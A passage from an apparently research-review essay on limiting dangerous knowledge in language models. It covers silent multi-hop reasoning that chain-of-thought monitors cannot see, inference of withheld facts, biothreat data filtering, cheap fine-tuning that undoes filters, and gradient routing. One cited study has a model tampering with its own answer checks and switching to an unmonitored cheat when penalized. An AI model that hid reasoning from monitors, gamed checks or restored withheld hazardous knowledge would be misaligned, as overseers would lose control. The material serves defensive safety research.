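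Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge to the second pass as an input word, much as if the model had written it down. Two of the three versions became almost perfect when training rewarded only the final answer. Under ordinary next-token training, the best version reached an average peak of 78%, then usually got worse, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. It still recalled both facts during the decline. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the second step, and it still occurred after they removed the parts of the training signal that came from chance features of the particular training set.

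The decline was an unintended effect of training, though it resembles a block on composition. It affected questions throughout the second world and varied widely from run to run.

These findings suggest that removing every document that connects A with B could help if the remaining documents state each fact only on its own, because a model may make little use of such facts as the second step of a silent inference. But textbooks and papers in a real field such as chemistry constantly combine the field's facts with one another. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained could take facts it had seen combined with others and combine them in new pairs. If large models behave the same way, seeing facts combined within each field could be enough to let them combine facts across fields. However, that experiment did not separate two domains, and Zhang and Chen tested chains within one world, so neither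 shows what happens when a model learns two densely connected fields from documents that never link them.

### Real facts and longer chains

Recent models are much better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps than those that Balesni and colleagues tested. In a test from January 2026, models had to answer questions about real facts immediately. For example, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The facts were unrelated enough that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

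GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Newer models generally did better, although Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend partly on filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect to adding the numbers. Reading the numbers would not reveal b to a monitor, even though the model may be using those positions to find it.

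The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. The tester worked around this by supplying the beginning of the answer and marking a response wrong if it included any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes produced written reasoning that the service did not return, which would make the scores too high. The unusual setup may also have made the model perform worse.

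Two-hop chains are a hard case because the model cannot begin the second step until it has finished the first. If it only has to add two facts, it can look them up at the same time. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for such a sum, for example an element's atomic number plus a person's age at death. A harmful combination may also consist of facts that a model can look up independently, in which case scores on two-hop chains would understate its ability to combine them.

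Models are much better at combining facts that are in the prompt than facts they must recall. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested both cases on DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, all three models were right at least 94% of the time on chains of up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts, all of which they knew, their accuracy was 37% to 64% on two-step chains and at most 12% on chains of four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy on six-step chains was 36% to 71%. An agent that searches for documents, or a user who pastes them in, can therefore avoid much of the difficulty that separate training creates.

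Models do not automatically learn to combine facts, even when all the facts are in the prompt. For *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens each, and gave them a very simple test before any fine-tuning. Three sentences in the prompt give people's birth years, and three more each say that somebody else was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, which would improve models' ability to combine facts in general, not only for useful purposes.

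### The newest models

Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of which he wrote himself. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on every prompt. Four of the prompts are progressively longer versions of the same chain. The shortest starts from Belgrade and asks for the inventor the city's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

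| Starting point of the chain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, and the national capital farthest downstream on it | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, and the longest river that flows through it | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The test is informal. Subramani selected these examples because he found them instructive, and each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the figures don't establish how often a model would succeed on other chains of the same length. The test does show Astra making several lookups in a row without writing any down, and becoming less reliable as the chain grows.

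A more systematic comparison points in the same direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) presents the UK AI Security Institute's results on what models can do without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of problem difficulty. Mathematics problems also test much more than the recall of two facts, so the increase does not show a sevenfold improvement in combining facts.

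Better pretraining appears to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models reason better without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting the next token. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Looping could be one of them, given the results on small models, but the idea that Astra is a looped transformer is speculation, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

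If ordinary progress in pretraining improves silent composition, a developer cannot count on keeping it weak without giving up some of that progress. The failures that Balesni and colleagues observed would then offer less protection with each generation of models, and they never applied to a model that could write down its intermediate steps. Monitors that look for b in the chain of thought would also become less reliable. But chains of thirty links are still far longer than any in these tests, so for now a model working through one would probably have to write down many of the intermediate results, and a monitor could look for them there.

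## Recovering withheld knowledge from what remains

In the tests of two-hop reasoning, the models had learned both facts and only had to connect them. If a developer withholds one of the facts, the model cannot connect them unless it works out the missing one. It may be able to do so, because documents can contain evidence of a fact without stating it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*. It is inductive because the model generalizes from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations appear only in the training data, not in the prompt.

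### Inferring a hidden fact

In one of their five tasks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances and directions between each of these places and cities identified by their real names. The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model could not pick a close neighbor. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. No document identified City 50337 as Paris. Without writing out any reasoning, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. On questions about local food with wrong options from neighboring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

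The other tasks used invented coins, functions and variables:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city each name stood for | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
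| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | The definition of each function | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden variables were odd or even | The value of each variable, 0 or 1 | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

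GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Performance was unreliable, especially when the smaller model had to learn a complex structure. Combining two inferred functions was harder than inferring one. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two.

The models probably made these inferences during training. GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. A model that cannot solve the problem with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to solve it by recalling them when questioned. If so, the inferred fact is already in the weights before anyone asks about it, and a monitor that reads prompts cannot detect the inference.

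The tasks made the inference unusually easy to learn, because thousands of observations in the same format all pointed to one hidden fact. Evidence of a withheld fact in ordinary training data would be sparser and mixed with irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that dangerous subjects would require, but they were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

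Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a related ability, finding the most plausible explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one of the three styles, presented the answers as the model's own, and asked the model for its name.

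After at least one answer in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without seeing any answers, so the answers account for only part of that figure. GPT-4o did not correctly identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none. In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that begin with vowels. Having read the descriptions earlier made this behavior easier to learn. A model that had read them used such words half the time after four rounds, while a model that had not read them needed all seven.

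Later work has found other inferences of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to write insecure code from examples alone and could then state that its code was insecure.

Reasoning in writing helps models infer more from what they know, within limits. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models trained to reason in writing about facts they had learned did about as well on some tests, such as syllogisms, as a model with the entire training set in its prompt. The skill carried over to new sets of facts, but written reasoning helped much less when no chain of training facts led to the answer. Withholding should therefore work best for arbitrary facts, which nobody could deduce from general principles, and worst for conclusions that follow from what the model still knows.

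### Learning a skill from related data

All these experiments used fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models from scratch and withheld individual skills throughout training. One of the skills was responding to check in chess. A player whose king is under attack must end the attack at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. They trained some of the models only on games without checks.

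Marosi and Antal then showed these models the first check in new games. In 65% to 68% of cases, the legal reply that the models ranked highest was the one the human player had chosen, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. This result overstates the models' ability, because the test included only legal replies and mostly measured whether a model could tell good moves from bad ones.

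A stricter test offered the same two quiet moves, such as king moves, in a pair of positions. One move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The largest model, with 163 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. A model that ignored the board would have scored zero. The models had therefore learned a good deal about the rule, but not all of it, from games in which it never applied.

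The models learned partly from closely related positions. A player may not expose their king to attack even when it is not in check, and this rule matters in many positions in ordinary games. When the researchers also stopped a model from learning from those positions, the contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they removed random groups of positions. A developer who wants to withhold a skill thoroughly may therefore have to withhold related skills too.

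For chess, Marosi and Antal found a simple formula for the effect of an incomplete filter. Let *f* be the fraction of a skill's training examples that remain, and let τ be the contribution of all the other data, relative to what the skill's own examples add. The odds that the filtered model responds legally, divided by the same odds for an unfiltered model, are

(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

As the model improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. If the filter removes every example (*f* = 0), the filtered model's odds start at 13% of the unfiltered model's and fall to 1.5%. If the filter misses 3% of the examples, the figures are 16% and 4.4%. Missing that 3% makes little difference at first but eventually triples the filtered model's odds. The formula fits chess closely and also fits an experiment with country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it was less accurate for other skills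 unless the researchers adjusted it to each one.

According to this formula, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both improve. They also become easier to teach. When Marosi and Antal returned the missing chess examples late in training, the models needed less than 1% of the data a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3% to 8% including a short warm-up on other data. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an equally difficult but arbitrary rule as to learn the real one, so they had not simply become faster at learning in general.

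A model can have this readiness and still score low. The researchers trained a model on chemical formulas written as text, but withheld the digits that close a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 where a ring should close. Two training steps after the researchers restored the digits, the probability was 0.36.

### A model trained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on knowledge closer to a real danger. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, whose multiple-choice questions test harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

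The filter began with a list of 6,178 scientific terms. If a document contained at least two of them, the filter either removed it from the training data or sent it to a second program, a classifier, for review. In tests, the list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were relevant in a set of scientific papers and 44% in a broader set, so roughly half were harmless. The relevant share was probably lower still on ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer. The 98% figure may be too high for real training data, since the test documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

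The strong filter removed every document that the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter also removed every flagged document in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier and removed about 5% of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four answers. Guessing would score 25% on either version. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

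| Training data | Biology, with options | Biology, without options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the questions had no answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but with options they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that margin may come from inference based on ordinary biology, and some from documents the filter missed or clues in the questions.

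Filtering was less effective in an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Its score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which left two thirds of its advantage over guessing. A document filter can also miss dangerous material in mostly harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models learn effectively from short passages within documents, and a document filter can remove those passages only by discarding a lot of harmless text around them.

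O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 24,453 biology papers, making two passes that totaled about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

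These results show that a model of this size does not reconstruct most of the withheld facts when it answers without writing out its reasoning. They are weak evidence about a stronger model with time to reason. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction training and answered without a chain of thought, and most questions tested individual facts rather than conclusions drawn from several. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. That description fits a single experimental result much better than a capability that draws on ordinary knowledge from several fields.

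### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that a user or a search tool provides. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who has the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because the questions then required only the ability to read and reason, which the models had kept, as the researchers intended.

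Circuit breaking is a safeguard that scrambles a network's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. Adding it stopped the models from answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards worked when the models were fine-tuned and also given the abstract.

An earlier version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) plays down the risk from search tools, because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model. This argument is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, but much less so when the answer requires a long chain of facts and the user mainly needs the model's help in fitting them together.

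### The rederivation objection

If models can infer missing facts, learn them quickly and use them from a prompt, withholding knowledge may become pointless as models improve. This objection also applies to GRAM, Roland and colleagues' model with switchable modules, because switching off a module is meant to have the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A reply published with their account of GRAM considers the case of an advanced model that reads a huge amount of virology in its prompt and derives instructions for a biological weapon.

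The reply is that the developer of a closed model can monitor what goes into the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions, and that deriving knowledge again takes more computation than recalling it. The model may first have to read millions of tokens of virology. Withholding the knowledge is therefore no worse than letting the model learn it, and it makes misuse more expensive.

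The first point holds for prompts to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. If somebody without access to the virology module pastes in a virology textbook, the developer can see it. But a monitor that flags every such text would also stop students and doctors. If the pasted material is harmless on its own, the monitor has to detect that it completes a harmful combination, which requires the same list of combinations as any other block.

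The monitor also misses knowledge that the model reconstructs from its own weights. Treutlein and colleagues' models would have received only a question about City 50337. The developer could still catch the result in the chain of thought or the answer, or find it by testing the model before release. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can also combine knowledge outside any one model by gathering permitted answers separately.

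How much extra computation a model needs to rederive withheld knowledge depends on what the user already knows. Someone who doesn't know which part of virology matters may need the model to read millions of tokens, while someone who knows which paper is missing needs only the abstract, as in the *Deep Ignorance* test. Withholding knowledge from a hosted model therefore most hinders people who don't know what to look for, who are also the people a model with the complete knowledge would help most.

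Nobody monitors the prompts given to a downloadable model, so the first point no longer applies. The only remaining obstacle is the effort of rederiving the withheld knowledge, which is small if the user can find the right documents.

Users can also restore the knowledge permanently by fine-tuning, and the compute for this is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins. They filtered viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on viral proteins. Restoring the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. The researchers also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and that a user with suitable data could undo the filter for less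 than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be even harder to put together. Data quality mattered in their experiments, where training on the selected papers restored more knowledge than training on an equal amount of text that the filter had removed.

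That obstacle is smallest when a harmful conclusion follows from harmless facts. If the withheld domain B is an ordinary field, its textbooks and papers are openly available. A user who wants to restore B can have the model learn the whole field and make the connections itself, to the extent that it is able. The user does not need a secret collection of documents or a list of the harmful combinations.

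It is unclear whether restoring knowledge becomes harder as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more compute and a larger share of their original training data. Marosi and Antal found that the data needed to reach a fixed level of skill fell as models improved, and they cite *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for a similar trend in medical knowledge. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size, a standard that rises with size, and they gave all their models the same amount of training data. The fixed standard is more relevant to an attacker who needs a particular level of ability.

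Developers can make withheld knowledge harder to recover. Keeping a model from ever learning a skill already helps. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge while training on filtered data. At regular intervals, they adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

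If the same factor applied to the protein models, a cost of $80 would become $1,600. That might deter a casual user, but it would hardly deter a funded group.

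## Gradient routing: confining a domain to removable parameters

A data filter protects a model only from the documents it catches. Gradient routing is meant to address the ones it misses. The model trains on every document, but the developer chooses in advance which part of the network may learn from the dangerous ones and can delete that part afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique and tested it on training data in which only some of the unwanted documents were labeled.

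### How the masks work

Training programs compute gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backward through the network. If a value *v* inside the network feeds into several later values, its effect on the loss is the sum of its effects through each of them. Gradient routing multiplies every term of that sum by a weight α:

*g*(*v*) = Σ α(*v*,*u*) · *g*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here *g*(*v*) is the routed gradient of the loss with respect to *v*, the sum runs over the values *u* that *v* feeds into directly, and *g*(*L*) = 1. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The α values for one example form its mask, and the developer can give different masks to different documents or tokens. The masks affect only the backward pass, so the whole network still helps predict every token.

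A network with two weights can show the effect. Its output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)². Both weights start at 0 and have the same gradient, −(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂), so ordinary training raises them together until each reaches 0.5. Deleting *w*₂ then leaves an output of 0.5, half of what the network had learned. If a mask blocks the gradient to *w*₁, only *w*₂ changes. It rises to 1, and deleting it leaves an output of 0.

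Suppose the developer failed to label some of the examples, so they can update both weights. If these examples come after *w*₂ has reached 1, the output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and *w*₁ stays at 0. If they are mixed in from the start, *w*₁ grows too. When half of the examples are unlabeled and the steps are small, every example updates *w*₂ but only half update *w*₁, so *w*₂ ends up twice as large.

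| Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output after deleting *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routed, all examples labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Routed, unlabelled examples come last | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Routed, half unlabelled throughout | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With half the labels missing, a filter would do worse than routing. It would discard the labelled examples, but the network would still fully learn the correct output from the unlabelled ones, and there would be no separate part to delete.

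### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues' procedure for language models has three steps. "Expand" adds new neurons to some layers. "Route" trains the model from scratch, using masks to steer learning from the forget set into the new neurons. "Ablate" deletes those neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmless text then repair some of the damage.

The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, using a collection of simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set the mask for each token according to how much more often it occurred in the forget stories than elsewhere. The routing was strongest for "tree", weaker for "bird" and almost absent for "the". For "tree", the α on the original neurons was −0.75, so training made those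 neurons worse at predicting the word.

When only some of the forget stories had labels, this procedure removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering withstood retraining best. Cloud and colleagues also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons removed almost nothing, so the routing had put the knowledge in the extra neurons of the routed model.

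Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. In a story that began with a kind girl named Lily, a routed model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", omitting a noun but keeping the sentence that needed it. A model trained on filtered data failed differently. Given an opening about a big oak tree, it turned the oak into a character named Bob who goes to a store for thread. Deleting a module is therefore not quite the same as never having trained the model on the subject.

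The team's largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions more on ordinary web text than on biology papers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two of the papers. Its loss was then 0.03 higher than the original model's on web text and 0.18 higher on biology papers. This comparison favors the method because the model had much less biology text to relearn from, with two papers against 32 batches of web text.

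### Why incomplete labels can be enough

Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result. The loss on biology was still 0.17 above the original, so the module had evidently learned more than the words assigned to it. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream. The tokens that came to align most closely with that number included the unrouted tokens "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

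They call this absorption and propose a three-step explanation. Routing some of the data creates features in the module that are useful for a wider range of text. These features then help to predict related unlabeled text. Because they have already reduced the error, training does little to make the rest of the network learn the same thing, just as *w*₁ stays at 0 once *w*₂ fits the target.

This explanation holds only if the module is active while the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own MLPs and uses only one domain's MLPs at a time. In DEMix, deleting the forget MLPs removed the knowledge only when every forget story was labelled. Otherwise, the retain MLPs learned about trees from the unlabelled stories because they could not use what the forget MLPs had already learned.

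*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to unwanted behavior. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by solving them or by tampering with the test of its own answer. Their monitor recognized only one form of tampering. When they penalized that form, the model learned another, which it used in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts to a removable adapter, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with the adapter and almost never without it.

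That experiment provides little evidence about absorption, because the forms of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during routed training. Tests in six small environments with a 135-million-parameter model provide better evidence. In those tests, routing the detectable forms was enough to suppress the undetectable ones too, although the researchers also penalized detected cheating by the version of the model without the adapter.

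### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original method blocks gradients at the outputs of neurons in a few layers. This disturbs the gradients of everything before those neurons, and it still lets forget text change the weights that carry the neurons' output back into the residual stream. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero just before the update. It applies to every layer, and its module includes attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) as well as MLP neurons.

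The developer sorts the training data into three groups:

| Data | Prediction uses | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "forget" | The whole network | The module only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The module and the rest |
| Labelled "retain" | The network without the module | The rest only |

Training on the last group gets the rest of the network used to working alone, so that deleting the module does less damage.

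In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In each layer, the module had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. They then left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Missing even a few stories made filtering noticeably less effective, while SGTM's performance declined slowly. Filtering matched SGTM only when it caught every Spanish story. However, SGTM learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

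The researchers measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network by finding how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match SGTM's performance on Spanish after deletion. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM processed 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.007, compared with 1 for a filter. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

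These ratios may make the leak look smaller than it is, because a model learns far more from the first million tokens of a new language than from each later million. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. Spanish and English also have fairly distinct vocabularies, so they are probably easier to separate than virology and the rest of biology.

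Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the updates that individual stories produced in each part of a trained model when no mask applied. Spanish stories mainly updated the module. But the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, with those from English only slightly larger. The size of the updates therefore doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

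### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test was closer to real use. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labeled articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier and added no artificial errors. The labels were already imperfect, since an article filed under medicine may contain a good deal of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

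They converted each model's loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach that loss, using curves of the form loss = α · *C*^(−β), where *C* is compute and α and β are fitted constants. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would do as well with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
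| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing those removed. SGTM left the least biology knowledge, equivalent to about 1% of the original compute, compared with 4% or 5% after filtering. But it also removed much more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the models when they are equally good at the retained subjects, and on that comparison SGTM was always worse at biology, though it needed more compute to reach the same point. They found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead.

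The deletion also resisted fine-tuning about as well as if the model had never trained on the biology articles. The researchers trained each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the text it is meant to forget, needed only 13 million. However, the SGTM model's loss fell faster at first than that of an equally capable model trained with the weak filter, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed.

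The default settings have a serious drawback for a developer who wants to restrict access to biology instead of removing it. The model was already poor at biology before the module was deleted, with a penalty of 85%, so trusted users would get little from the full version. Looser masks and a larger module lowered that penalty to 30%. Deleting the module then raised it to 88%, somewhat less than filtering achieved. Confining a subject strictly to a small module seems to make the subject harder to learn.

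All these measurements are of loss because the models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities. In a real training run, dangerous material would also make up much less than 4% of the training data.

Researchers have since used SGTM to study whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. Earlier studies of this question had varied the data or the algorithm but not the model itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models with 254 million parameters, in which SGTM separated biology from the rest of Wikipedia to increasing degrees. It reports that the more the knowledge overlaps, the more unlearning damages what the model should keep.

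### A separate mask for every source

With SGTM, the developer has to decide before training which domain may need to be removed. That is a problem if someone later discovers a harmful combination that depends on a fact nobody thought to isolate. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models, called NULLs, in which a developer can switch off any one of millions of sources after training.

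A NULL has two kinds of MLP neurons. Backbone neurons are active for every document, while each source uses a small random selection from a large pool of sink neurons. The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Every layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks the 100, so there is no need to store a list of each article's sinks. Two articles have on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common.

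This method separates knowledge without a gradient mask. When the model trains on an article, only the sinks selected for that article are on, and the rest neither contribute nor learn. The backbone and the selected sinks both receive the signal to learn a fact, but every other article also changes the backbone, while each sink is active for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore fit the fact first, the error disappears, and what the backbone had learned of the fact fades as other articles overwrite it. Facts that many articles repeat remain in the backbone.

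Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than the average for plausible wrong answers. To remove an article, they replaced its sinks with those selected for the most similar article. The model's knowledge of facts that appeared in several articles barely changed, but it lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

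Some facts survived the removal of the only article that stated them. A model retrained without the article also got these facts right, so it had inferred them from other articles. NULLs closely reproduced this result because they remove only what a source alone contributed and leave knowledge that the model can infer from elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web text. Given the opening sentence of the first novel, the model referred to Hogwarts when the books' sinks were on and wrote about a city council when they were off. The model without those sinks also resisted adversarial prompts and fine-tuning about as well as a model that had never seen the books. By comparison, fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps. Isolation did not noticeably hurt general ability.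 The Wikipedia model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

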